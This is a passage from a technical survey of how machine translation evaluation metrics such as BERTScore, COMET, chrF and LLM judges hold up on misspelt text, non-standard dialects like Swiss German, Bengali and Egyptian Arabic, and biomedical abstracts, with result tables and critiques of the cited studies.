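Two differences from BERT-base could explain ByT5-small's resistance to unfamiliar spellings. ByT5-small works on bytes, and its best layer on the 2016 ratings was the first. The best layer was 17 for ByT5-base and 30 for ByT5-large. Vu and colleagues therefore ran each model with its default layer, its first layer and the average of all its layers.

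| Model | Clean: default | Clean: first | Clean: average | Attacked: default | Attacked: first | Attacked: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.318 | 0.284 | 0.311 | 0.033 | 0.174 | 0.133 |
| ByT5-small | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.293 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.141 |
| ByT5-base | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.315 | 0.061 | 0.264 | 0.063 |
| ByT5-large | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.316 | 0.036 | 0.262 | 0.085 |

At their default layers, ByT5-base and ByT5-large collapse almost as completely as BERT-base, so working on bytes does not by itself prevent the collapse. With first-layer vectors, all three sizes of ByT5 are within 0.002 of each other. Using the first layer also helps BERT-base, but only raises it to 0.174.

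Comparing BERT-base with ByT5-base roughly separates the effect of layer choice from that of byte input, though the two models also differ in size and training. Moving from the default layer to the first adds 0.141 for BERT and 0.203 for ByT5. Replacing BERT with ByT5 adds only 0.028 at the default layers and 0.090 at the first. The layer matters more, and bytes help mainly when the vectors come from an early layer.

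Vu and colleagues recommend first-layer ByT5 vectors for embedding-based evaluation, especially in less standard domains. On clean text, however, moving BERT-base to its first layer lowers tau from 0.318 to 0.284, and ByT5-base loses the same amount. A user would accept that loss only if the text was noisy enough. If BERT-base's correlation fell linearly between the clean and attacked results at both layers, the first layer would become the better choice once the visual attack changed about 6% of letters. The actual declines may not be linear, so this is only a rough guide, but a lightly edited web page could well fall below that level and a badly scanned document above it.

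The original layer for BERT-base was selected using 2016 ratings of clean text. This choice improved the metric by 0.034 on clean text but worsened it by 0.141 on heavily corrupted text, a loss that those ratings did not show.

### Bengali, Hindi, Xhosa and Zulu

A second experiment used uncorrupted text. Multilingual models' vocabularies contain fewer whole words for languages with little training text, so ordinary words in those languages are split into pieces more often. Vu and colleagues compared ByT5-small with multilingual BERT, the usual choice for languages other than English and Chinese, on WMT 2021 data for Bengali–Hindi and Xhosa–Zulu in both directions.

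| Translation | Unknown tokens per segment | Multilingual BERT | ByT5-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali to Hindi | 19.2 | 0.073 | 0.096 |
| Hindi to Bengali | 23.5 | 0.364 | 0.411 |
| Xhosa to Zulu | 28.9 | 0.266 | 0.311 |
| Zulu to Xhosa | 28.7 | 0.488 | 0.523 |

ByT5-small agrees with the raters better than BERT-base does in all four cases, by 0.023 to 0.047. On clean English it was behind by 0.028, so the order reverses here too. Because this reversal occurs on real text with normal spelling, it is better evidence about unfamiliar vocabulary than the earlier one.

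This evidence is still weak because each direction has only 2,500 to 4,500 segments and the differences are small. The comparison also changes the layer and the model's training together, and Vu and colleagues give no first-layer results for multilingual BERT. The number of unknown tokens doesn't predict the correlation either. Bengali to Hindi has the fewest unknown tokens and by far the lowest correlation, while Zulu to Xhosa has nearly the most and the highest correlation. Other differences between the datasets, such as how much the systems varied in quality, could explain this.

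### How far the corrupted references can take the argument

The experiment shows that BERTScore can agree well with human raters on a benchmark but hardly at all when the references for the same outputs are misspelt. It is less certain that BERTScore would fail in the same way on real noisy text.

One reason is that only the references were noisy. In practice, the odd spellings may be in the output, as when a system translates into a dialect without standard spelling, or in both texts. If the output and the reference misspell a word in the same way, the tokenizer splits it into the same pieces in both, and they match well. If the system makes the errors, its output is worse in a way that raters may notice, and whether the score should fall is a separate question.

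Reusing the old ratings was reasonable, since corrupting the outputs would have made those ratings doubtful. But no rater judged noisy text, so the experiment cannot show how well the metric's scores would match human ratings of such text.

The noise is also severe. If an attack changes each letter with a probability of 0.3, a five-letter word has a 17% chance of staying intact (0.7⁵) and a nine-letter word has a 4% chance. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), which tests a language-model system for scoring student answers, found that texts begin to look like random strings when 40% of the characters are wrong. The system's average score barely moved until about 30% were wrong. A system built on a language model can therefore tolerate far more noise than BERTScore did, although the ranking of individual answers may have changed while the average held steady.

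The same setting can do different amounts of damage depending on the attack. At 0.3, the visual attack changes ten of the 28 letters in Vu and colleagues' sample sentence. The keyboard attack changes only three, and a reader would have no trouble with the result, "No3 they have come to xn agrrement". The detailed figures are for the visual attack, which is among the attacks least like human typing errors.

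Milder noise can still substantially reduce agreement with human ratings. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole sentence, by correlating the similarity each model computed for two sentences with human ratings of how close their meanings are. When 10% of the characters were replaced at random, the correlations fell to between 51 and 63% of their values on clean text. The test resembles one of BERTScore, and the ratings again came from the clean sentences, but these models compare whole sentences rather than tokens.

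Vu and colleagues did not test RoBERTa-large either, although Zhang and colleagues recommend it for English. Its tokenizer can represent any symbol, so it never replaces a word with an "unknown" placeholder. Tao and colleagues found less disruption with this type of tokenizer than with others, but a wrong character still changed several times as many tokens as a deleted word. RoBERTa-large would probably lose some of its agreement with human ratings too, but these results don't show how much.

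The most important omission is a string-based metric such as chrF. chrF counts runs of characters, and a misspelled word keeps many of them. "Agreement" and "agrrement" share four of their seven three-letter runs, but they don't match at all under a metric that compares whole words. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes chrF++, a variant that also counts words, as penalizing spelling errors less for this reason. Even when the visual attack changes each letter with a probability of 0.3, about a third of the three-letter runs survive.

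First-layer ByT5 vectors may work in much the same way. After one layer, a letter's vector contains little information about its context, so its best match is likely to be the same letter in similar surroundings. If chrF also reached 0.26 under the attack, it would make sense to use chrF on noisy text, since it takes less compute and is easier to understand. If chrF fell well short, ByT5 would be adding something that character matching lacks. Running chrF on the corrupted references would settle this without new ratings.

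Some evidence suggests that other changes to a text can disrupt metrics more than misspellings do. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) changed words or characters in WMT's German–English data and looked for cases where the score dropped too far. Substituting words produced such cases more effectively than changing characters. BERTScore was also more robust on good translations than two trained metrics, COMET and BLEURT.

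### Reliance on shared words

If BERTScore recognises paraphrases less well than intended, misspellings will lower its scores more, because they remove the exact matches those scores depend on.

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated how much each of four kinds of similarity contributes to a metric's score. They fitted the equation

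score = α × meaning + β × syntax + γ × shared words + δ × word forms + error

to WMT translations into English from 2015 to 2017. Human ratings stand for meaning, a comparison of sentence structures for syntax, and a one-word version of BLEU for shared words. Word forms means similarity in grammatical features such as tense. They scaled all the measures to the same spread so that the weights are comparable.

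| Metric | Meaning | Syntax | Shared words | Word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

For BERTScore, shared words have more than twice as much weight as meaning, and the four measures together explain 74% of the variation in its scores. The imbalance is larger on a separate set of English sentence pairs, where the weights are 0.67 for shared words and 0.12 for meaning.

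These weights probably exaggerate how much the metrics depend on shared words rather than meaning. Human ratings are a noisy measure of meaning, while a program can count shared words without error. When two measures are as strongly correlated as these, a regression tends to give the noisy one too little weight and the exact one too much.

A second test by Kaster and colleagues avoids the problem. They took a sentence A, a paraphrase B with few of the same words, and a sentence C with nearly all the same words in a different order. A good metric should rate B as closer to A than C is. In one of their examples, A is "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", and C has "dive lobster" in place of "lobster dive". Over 1,452 such sets, the metrics clearly rated C as closer. On 100 sets from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs with swapped words, they rated B and C more equally,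 with B slightly closer, though BERTScore and MoverScore favoured B less than some other metrics did. The first result may make the metrics look somewhat worse than they are, since some of the rearranged sentences are clumsy but still understandable.

Zhang and colleagues had used PAWS to argue that BERTScore is robust. They measured how often a true paraphrase gets a higher score than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore fell from 0.761 on ordinary question pairs to 0.685 on PAWS, while BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527. So BERTScore depends less on shared words than BLEU does, but still more than a measure of meaning should. It remained the highest-scoring untrained metric on PAWS, but CharacTER, which counts character edits, was not far behind at 0.650, and chrF++ rose from 0.577 to 0.608.

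Newer work on text for software developers shows similar signs. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) used BERTScore with several language models to separate valid text from text with added noise. Depending on the model, the results could be no better than random guessing. The study attributes this to the scores depending more on which tokens are present than on whether their order is meaningful.

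### Newer models and ways to resist noise

More recent language models still have this problem. *SAGE* (2025) tests whether embedding models and other similarity measures rate a text as closer to a superficially altered copy than to a summary of it. The alterations include deleting every tenth character and replacing "e" with 3. On three collections of long texts, Google's gemini-embedding-001 scored between 0.298 and 0.333, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.030 or less. These scores also reflect alterations other than spelling changes.

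Tao and colleagues made a fairer comparison than the one between BERT and ByT5 by giving the same further training to CANINE, a character-based model, and three models with ordinary tokenizers. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of the correlation with human ratings that it had on clean text, while the others kept 49 to 55%. When words were missing instead, all four kept 85 to 90%, which suggests that CANINE's advantage comes from working on characters and not from being a better model overall.

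Training on noisy text is another option. When half of the training pairs consisted of a clean sentence and a misspelt copy, BERT-base kept 59% of its correlation at the same noise level, up from 52%. The gain is smaller than CANINE's, but this method needs no new kind of model, and Tao and colleagues report only a small loss on clean text.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps an ordinary tokenizer but builds each token's input vector from the token's bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spellings start out with similar vectors. One misspelt word in a prompt changed the predictions of a model with these vectors less than those of a model with ordinary ones. The evidence comes from next-token prediction, so whether these vectors would help a metric is still a guess.

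Vu and colleagues planned to try models that process text as an image, where a misspelling changes a few pixels and leaves the rest of the word in place. Tang and colleagues tested one of these, PIXEL, on classification. With 40% typing errors, PIXEL lost 3.5% of its accuracy on clean text for film reviews and 7.2% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, while BERT lost 20.4% and 23.7%.

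BERTScore uses a model's vectors without training them for the task, and PIXEL's vectors work poorly without that training. When Tang and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged vectors, PIXEL reached 66.7% accuracy on the film reviews, compared with 86.1% for BERT. Full training raised PIXEL's accuracy to 85.9%. A pixel-based metric would therefore probably need training on human ratings, and would then depend on the domains those ratings came from.

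A simpler approach is to combine an embedding-based metric with a string-based one. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) tested this on text written to match a particular person's style, using a scale that adjusts for chance and for how well humans agree. Embedding-based metrics together scored 0.53, and adding string-based metrics raised this to 0.59. Most of the gain came from judgements of style (0.48 to 0.58) and factual accuracy (0.36 to 0.44). The texts were not especially noisy, but the result shows that string-based metrics can supply information that embeddings lack, and they take little compute to add.

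## Dialects without standard spelling, tested with real raters

Vu and colleagues used a program to misspell their references because nobody had rated real noisy text. Writing in some dialects is naturally noisy. Swiss German has no official spelling, so people write it roughly as they speak it, and two people may spell a word differently without either being wrong. For example, "six" can be "sechs" or "sächs". Native readers accept both, so a metric that takes points off for one of them is wrong.

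A metric should always ignore the difference between two accepted spellings of a dialect word, but how it should treat other kinds of odd spelling is less clear. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compared the instructions given to translators for four social media datasets. For stretched words such as "yesss", one dataset required standard spelling and the other three required an equally stretched translation, so whether a metric should penalise "yesss" depends on the dataset.

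### Ratings from Bern and Zurich

Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, tested metrics on translation from English into the dialects of Bern and Zurich. The source texts were news articles from WMT's 2019 test set, so the topics were typical of standard benchmarks and only the output language was new. A native speaker of each dialect translated all 1,997 sentences to provide the references.

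For each dialect, nine neural systems from the company Textshuttle and one rule-based system produced the outputs. The rule-based system rewrote a Standard German translation word by word, with unpredictable results for past tenses and genitives. Native speakers scored the outputs from 0 to 100. They saw the English source but not the reference, so they could not reward an output for matching the reference's spelling.

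The trained metrics in the comparison are versions of COMET. COMET-20 and COMET-22 use a reference, while COMET-20-QE and COMET-Kiwi do not. Their language model had no Swiss German in its pretraining text, and their training ratings included Standard German. Aepli and colleagues thought this might bias the metrics towards standard spellings.

| Metric | System pairs in the right order | Pearson's r, systems: Bern | Zurich | Kendall's tau, segments: Bern | Zurich |
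|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.0% | 0.728 | 0.587 | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| chrF++ | 75.3% | 0.806 | 0.665 | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| COMET-20 | 76.6% | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.205 | 0.227 |
| COMET-22 | 76.6% | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.184 | 0.212 |
| COMET-20-QE | 67.5% | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 63.6% | 0.952 | 0.876 | 0.146 | 0.142 |

The system-level correlations would reassure most users, but the segment-level correlations are too weak to be reassuring. Ignoring ties, a tau between 0.076 and 0.227 means a metric puts only 54 to 61% of translation pairs in the right order.

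Even the system-level results depend on the statistic. COMET-Kiwi has the highest Pearson's r for Bern but the lowest pairwise accuracy. Accuracy covers only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed by a statistically significant amount, and it pools both dialects. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/77, which suggests that 77 of the 90 possible pairs qualified. If so, COMET-Kiwi ranked 49 pairs correctly, BLEU 57 and COMET-22 59. A developer who relied on COMET-Kiwi would have picked the system that raters judged worse in more than a third of these pairs.

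Some of the mismatch may come from the pooling, since COMET-Kiwi could have made most of its mistakes on Zurich. But a few very weak systems can also inflate Pearson's r, and the choice of systems made this likely. Aepli and colleagues picked neural systems they expected to differ noticeably, instead of the nine best, and added the rule-based one. The metrics that use a reference also had similar counts. COMET-22 beat BLEU by two pairs, which is too few to recommend one over the other for ranking systems.

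### How much of the weakness comes from the dialect

Segment-level agreement can be low on standard languages too. Aepli and colleagues ran the same metrics on part of WMT's 2022 data, where COMET-22's tau was 0.343 for English–German, 0.137 for English–Chinese and 0.019 for German–English. Its tau for the Swiss German dialects of Bern and Zurich, 0.184 and 0.212, falls within that range. Low agreement on Swiss German therefore does not alone show that the dialect caused it.

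Comparing the metrics with each other is more informative. On English–German, COMET-22's tau was 0.174 higher than BLEU's (0.343 against 0.169). On the two Swiss dialects, the gap was only 0.042 and 0.049, because BLEU's tau hardly changed while COMET-22's fell by more than a third. If the Swiss German outputs had merely been closer together in quality, both taus should have fallen. This suggests that much of what COMET-22 had learned about judging German did not transfer to the dialects.

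That reading needs some caution, because experts marked errors in the English–German outputs while the Swiss raters gave scores out of 100, and the systems also differed. chrF++ complicates it too, because its tau was 0.146 on English–German and about half that on Swiss German, even though it has no language model and gives credit for partly matching spellings. BLEU did better than chrF++ on segments in both dialects. These results don't support the hope that character matching would solve the spelling problem.

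### Two spellings and one changed meaning

A correlation cannot show whether spelling caused a metric's mistakes. Aepli and colleagues therefore built a second test from outputs that raters had scored 100. They paired different perfect translations of the same source, A and B, and then changed the meaning of one of them by hand to make C:

- A: "Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde."
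- B: "Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde."
- C: "Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde."

A and B both mean that six members of staff have been treated for injuries, while C means that they have been punished for the injuries. A differs from B in three of its seven words, but from C in only one.

The metric scores all three in the usual way, against the reference, the source or both. Writing s for a score, the metric passes if

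|s(A) − s(B)| < min(s(A), s(B)) − s(C)

C must score lower than both correct translations, A and B, by more than the difference between A's and B's scores.

A crude metric that gives the share of words matching the reference fails on this example whichever spellings the reference uses. If the reference is identical to A, the scores are 7/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 6/7 for C, so the sentence about punishment scores higher than B, a correct translation. If the reference is identical to B, the scores are 4/7 for A, 7/7 for B and 3/7 for C. The metric now ranks both correct translations above C, but it still fails because A is only 1/7 above C and 3/7 below B. A failure therefore means that spelling changed the scores at least as much as meaning did, but not always that the metric scored a wrong translation above a correct one.

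Existing metrics passed 12 to 31% of the time. chrF++ had the lowest rates, 12% for Bern and 15% for Zurich, and BLEU reached 14% and 19%. COMET-20, COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi passed 24 or 25% of the Bern triples and 29 to 31% of the Zurich ones.

Aepli and colleagues describe these rates as far below a random success rate of 50%, which is the wrong baseline for a condition on three scores. Suppose a metric gives A, B and C independent scores from the same continuous distribution.

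1. C must get the lowest of the three scores, which happens with a probability of 1/3.
2. The gap between the two higher scores must be smaller than the gap between the middle and lowest scores. If the distribution is symmetric, either gap is equally likely to be the smaller, so the probability is 1/2.
3. Which sentence comes last has no bearing on the sizes of the gaps, so the probability of passing is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%.

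A skewed distribution changes the second step. With a long tail of low scores, the lower gap tends to be wider, which raises the chance of passing. That chance is 2/9, or 22%, for an exponential distribution with its tail on the low side. It can never exceed 1/3, because passing still requires C to come last.

Against the lower baseline, the three better COMET versions do better than chance instead of far worse. The Zurich rates are all consistent with 124 triples, of which COMET-22 would have passed 38, compared with about 21 for random scores. BLEU, chrF++ and COMET-20-QE stay close to the random rate or below it. A metric can easily fall below the random rate because real scores aren't independent. C is nearly a copy of A, so a metric that responds mostly to spelling will score the two similarly and pass very rarely.

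The metrics still perform poorly after the correction. A robust metric would pass nearly every time, but the best existing one failed on more than two thirds of the triples. The correction does change the interpretation, because the COMET versions have picked up some information about meaning in a dialect that was absent from their language model's pretraining data.

### Dialect text and artificial typos in training

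Aepli and colleagues then trained their own versions of COMET to try two remedies. The first continued the language model's pretraining on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web before training the metric on human ratings. The second left the pretraining unchanged and added noise to the rated texts, changing, deleting or adding one character in each of a random 15% of the tokens in a sentence. They added this noise to the source, the output and the reference but kept the human score, so the model could learn that a one-character difference has little bearing on quality.

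They also continued the pretraining on German, English, French, Hindi and Chinese, with and without Swiss German. The table shows the results for the metrics that use a reference.

| Training | Kendall's tau: Bern | Zurich | Triples passed: Bern | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.180 | 0.194 | 22% | 23% |
| With noise | 0.223 | 0.233 | 24% | 29% |
| With five other languages | 0.212 | 0.230 | 24% | 27% |
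| With Swiss German | 0.286 | 0.317 | 32% | 35% |
| With Swiss German and noise | 0.271 | 0.304 | 29% | 32% |
| With Swiss German and the five others | 0.286 | 0.316 | 36% | 45% |

Further pretraining on Swiss German text helped most, raising tau for Bern from 0.180 to 0.286, higher than any existing metric reached. Only part of this gain comes from the dialect, because further pretraining on the five other languages already raised tau to 0.212. Noise produced less than half the gain of Swiss German text, and combining the two gave slightly worse results than the text alone. A likely reason is that random typos differ from the spellings people use. Swiss writers alternate between "si" and "sy", for example, but have no reason to write "sq". Noise remains an option for dialects with too little text for pretraining.

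The metric without a reference gained even more at the system level. It ordered 49 of the 77 pairs correctly at first, 65 with Swiss German text, and 69 with noise as well. It has no reference to compare the output with, so its scores presumably depend more on how well it handles the output's language.

Specialising a metric in one dialect can make it worse at evaluating other languages. Pretraining on Swiss German alone lowered the reference-based metric's system-level r on WMT's English–Chinese data from 0.626 to 0.450. Mixing in the five other languages raised it to 0.636 and kept the gains for Bern and Zurich. The mixed version also passed the most triples, though fewer than half.

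### Dialects with fixed spelling

Aepli and colleagues modelled their test on an earlier one, which the 50% baseline suits. The earlier test comes from *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023), which studied Indian and US English, Brazilian and European Portuguese, and the Mandarin of mainland China and Taiwan. These varieties have established spellings, so they differ from each other in consistent ways.

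The test checks whether a metric scores the same meaning in another dialect above a changed meaning. If the US English reference is "as recently as April", the metric should score the Indian English "recently only in April" above "as recently as May". For Portuguese and Mandarin, the reference is a human translation into one dialect. The metric should score a human translation into the other dialect above a machine translation of an English source whose meaning has been altered. A metric that assigned scores at random would pass half the time.

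Sun and colleagues also proposed an extra pretraining stage called NANO as a remedy. The model receives a sentence and a label such as "Indian English" and learns to decide whether they match. The labels come from a language identification program and from the country codes in web addresses. Developers then train the model on human ratings as usual. The table gives success rates for existing metrics and for new ones built on two sizes of mT5, a multilingual language model.

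| Metric | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 49% | 35% | 35% |
| chrF | 46% | 35% | 36% |
| BLEURT | 53% | 59% | 59% |
| mT5-XL without NANO | 55% | 57% | 51% |
| mT5-XL with NANO | 54% | 65% | 59% |
| mT5-XXL without NANO | 57% | 82% | 74% |
| mT5-XXL with NANO | 57% | 81% | 74% |

On Portuguese and Mandarin, BLEU and chrF scored the version with the altered meaning higher about two times in three. NANO added 8 points on both languages at the XL size but nothing at the larger XXL size. On the standard benchmark, WMT's 2020 ratings, NANO raised the XL model's agreement from 49.2 to 54.2, and the XXL model's stayed at about 58.

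Model size made a larger difference than NANO. Without NANO, the success rate on Portuguese rose from 39% for the smallest mT5 to 82% for the largest. The larger models may have learned both varieties from ordinary pretraining, where both are common and consistently spelled. Swiss German gives a model less to learn from because spellings vary from writer to writer. Aepli and colleagues built their own metrics on the base version of XLM-RoBERTa, so their results don't show how a much larger model would do on the triples.

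The Portuguese and Mandarin results probably overstate the effect of dialect. Two translators choose different words even when they share a dialect, so the human translation in the other dialect differs from the reference because of the translator as well as the dialect. As a control, Sun and colleagues checked that metrics prefer a machine translation of the original source to one of the altered source, but those two outputs come from the same program and are otherwise very similar. A second human translation in the reference's own dialect would have separated the effect of dialect from that of ordinary paraphrase.

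### Newer ratings for Bengali and Arabic dialects

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend the question to other languages, mostly with small sets of ratings. In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of five Bengali dialects rate 125 translations, 25 per dialect, by how closely they matched a reference. Bengali dialects lack standard spelling, and writers disagree on where to put spaces, so the phrase for "does not feel good" can be written as three words or one.

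| Metric | Pearson's r | Spearman's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B | 0.524 | 0.595 |
| chrF | 0.470 | 0.485 |
| LLM judge, GPT-OSS 120B | 0.455 | 0.484 |
| BERTScore, Gemini vectors | 0.455 | 0.486 |
| BLEU | 0.401 | 0.438 |
| BERTScore, Bengali model | 0.379 | 0.420 |

Sami and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics fail catastrophically, but these correlations don't support so strong a claim. chrF's correlation matched or exceeded all the others except one judge's. They base their conclusion instead on Lin's concordance coefficient, which also falls when a metric's scores are higher, lower or more bunched than the raters' scores, even though these differences don't affect how the metric ranks translations. With 125 ratings, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.60, which covers every value of r in the table.

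The judges also penalized an acceptable spelling, which is the mistake this kind of test is meant to catch. One translation used a different spelling of the Noakhali word for "one", and the human rater gave it 10 out of 10. Gemma gave it 7 and GPT-OSS gave it 6, although the prompt included an instruction to accept spellings that sound the same.

Researchers disagree about how much correlation with human ratings is enough to trust an LLM judge. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.536 between a Gemini judge and native speakers of Lanna, a northern Thai dialect, and cites this as the reason for dropping the judge. Sami and colleagues adopted their best judge with a correlation of 0.595. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), on the Hutsul dialect of Ukrainian, relies mainly on an LLM judge and cites the Swiss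 German study as a reason to distrust metrics that use references. The Swiss German study did not test LLM judges, and the Hutsul study had no human ratings, so neither shows that a judge would be more reliable than those metrics.

An Arabic translation can be accurate but in the wrong dialect, a problem that also arose at WMT in 2025. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) asked four language models to translate 100 sentences into Egyptian Arabic. Human raters scored accuracy and dialect separately. EuroLLM got 93.0 for accuracy but only 36.4 for dialect, because it mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The other three got 93.4 to 96.3 for accuracy and 86.8 to 98.5 for dialect.

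A recent version of COMET scored Modern Standard Arabic higher than Egyptian Arabic, even when the reference was in Egyptian Arabic. BLEU, chrF and an LLM judge agreed well with the average of the human scores for accuracy and dialect. But there were only four systems, and nearly all the variation in that average came from dialect, since the accuracy scores spanned just 3.3 points. The test shows that COMET did not reward the requested dialect, but it provides little evidence about whether COMET can judge accuracy within Egyptian Arabic.

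Sun and colleagues call the missing ability dialect awareness. A dialect-aware metric, given the name of a dialect, should score a text in that dialect at least as high as an equivalent text in another dialect. COMET is not given the dialect's name. *LQM* (2026), which presents a scheme for marking translation errors, leaves COMET out of its Arabic comparison because COMET may be less reliable for these dialects.

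Spelling may account for less of the difficulty in Arabic than the Swiss examples suggest. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) compares one system's translations with references across dialects from 11 countries. Half of the reference words matched exactly. Differences in spelling and in attached word parts, such as prefixes, accounted for less than 10%, and entirely different words for 39.2%. Standardising the spelling and word forms in both texts raised the average BLEU-type score by only 1.59 points. Some of the different words were synonyms, such as "lāzim" and "darūrī" for "necessary", and others may have been mistranslations. Native speakers would have to check the source to tell which.

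## Metrics trained on human ratings from a few domains

COMET did poorly on Swiss German and Egyptian Arabic, yet Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) had earlier concluded in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* that trained metrics like COMET are better than the alternatives and "robust to different domains".

Their evidence came from news, social media, e-commerce text and customer conversations, with about 500 sentences from each domain. Experts rated translations with MQM for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. Trained metrics did better than string-based ones in all four domains. In the overall ranking, which averages a metric's rank over 201 comparisons, COMET-22 averaged 1.32, BERTScore 3.88, chrF 4.70 and BLEU 5.31. Unbabel, the company behind COMET, also advertised the 2022 model as generalising better across domains, citing ratings from the same benchmark.

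This evidence deserves some weight because the 2020 version of COMET had learned only from WMT ratings collected between 2017 and 2019, when the main task was news translation. Three of the four domains were therefore new to it, and it still beat the string-based metrics. But ranks don't show the size of a lead, and a metric can stay in first place while its advantage over BLEU nearly disappears. Freitag and colleagues also mention a contrary result from a Huawei team, which tested the metrics on 721 Chinese–English examples with deliberate errors and found that some metrics were sensitive to the style of the text.

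### How COMET learns to score

BERTScore applies a fixed rule to its vectors, while COMET learns the rule from human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) describe the steps in *COMET*.

1. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, processes the source, the output and the reference separately. It produces a vector for each token at every layer.
2. COMET mixes the layers into one vector per token, using weights that it learns in training, and then averages over the tokens. This leaves one vector per text: s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference.
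3. It compares h with s and with r, position by position, by multiplying the two numbers and by taking the size of their difference. It then joins the results to h and r in one long vector, x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|], where ⊙ stands for the position-by-position product.
4. A small neural network called the regressor turns x into a score.

For example, if each vector had only two positions, with h = (0.8, 0.1), r = (0.7, 0.4) and s = (0.6, 0.2), then h ⊙ r would be (0.56, 0.04), |h − r| would be (0.1, 0.3), and x would have twelve numbers. Real vectors have hundreds of positions.

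Training minimises the mean squared error, the average of (predicted score − human score)² over all rated translations. It adjusts only the regressor at first, and later the language model as well.

The regressor must learn from the ratings whether a difference of 0.3 in the second position reflects a serious mistake or a harmless paraphrase, because x doesn't contain that information. If such a difference usually accompanies errors in news but harmless variation in medical writing, COMET will score good medical translations too low, even if its vectors represent every word well.

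WMT's ratings would not reveal this problem, because the domains carry over from year to year. If a metric trained on news translations from 2017 to 2019 does well on those from 2020, this shows that it can handle new sentences and new systems, but does not test it on a new kind of text.

The first three versions of COMET give some idea of how much it helps to train a metric on the domain it is tested on, because only one of them was trained on WMT data. Rei and colleagues tested all three on WMT's 2019 news translations. The averages below cover eight language pairs with English as the source.

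| Metric | Human data used in training | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | None | 0.359 |
| chrF | None | 0.446 |
| BERTScore with XLM-RoBERTa | None | 0.497 |
| COMET-HTER | Corrections of IT and life-science translations | 0.503 |
| COMET-MQM | MQM ratings of customer-support chat | 0.521 |
| COMET-RANK | WMT news ratings from 2017 and 2018 | 0.587 |

The two versions trained on other domains barely beat BERTScore with the same language model, while COMET-RANK, which was trained on news, beat it by 0.090. The domain may not explain the whole difference, because COMET-RANK was also trained differently, on pairs of better and worse translations. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) reports that the company also trained the regressor directly on direct assessment (DA) scores for the 2020 competition.

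### Ratings of medical abstracts

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of the organisers' claim in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. They had linguists with medical experience use MQM to rate 21 systems' translations of biomedical abstracts from a specialised WMT task in 2021. This gave about 25,000 judgments in 11 language pairs.

They also commissioned new references, because the original ones were the published abstracts in the other language, which non-native speakers or translation programs might have written. A second group of linguists marked errors in the new references, and other translators corrected them.

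To check that the abstracts really differ from WMT's usual text, Zouhar and colleagues computed a vocabulary overlap coefficient on the English sources. If A and B are the sets of different words in two domains, then

overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The overlap is the number of shared words divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary. If chat messages use 1,000 different words, news uses more, and 600 words occur in both, the overlap is 0.6.

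| Domain | Average overlap with (other) WMT domains | Overlap with news |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.582 | 0.592 |
| Social media | 0.507 | 0.517 |
| E-commerce | 0.507 | 0.349 |
| News | 0.486 | – |
| Biomedical | 0.436 | 0.359 |

The paper emphasises the average, which is lowest for the biomedical abstracts. But the last column is more relevant to metrics trained mostly on news ratings, and in that column the abstracts are no further from news than e-commerce text is. Trained metrics kept their lead on e-commerce text in 2022, so if they do badly on abstracts, the share of new words is unlikely to be the whole reason. The coefficient is also crude, since it ignores word frequency and depends on how much text went into each vocabulary.

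### Comparing domains by the gain over string-based metrics

A metric's correlations on WMT text and on abstracts are not directly comparable, because range restriction and noisy ratings affect each set differently. In the biomedical data, for example, 72% of the segments have no errors, compared with 45% in WMT's. Zouhar and colleagues therefore look at how far a metric is ahead of a baseline in each domain:

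gain = the metric's tau − the average tau of BLEU, chrF and TER

TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. The baseline is 0.142 on WMT's 2022 data and 0.168 on the abstracts.

The method assumes that string-based metrics work equally well in every domain, which seems plausible because nobody has tuned them to a particular one. It also assumes that tau has a linear relationship with a metric's real quality, so that a gain of 0.05 reflects the same improvement at any level of tau.

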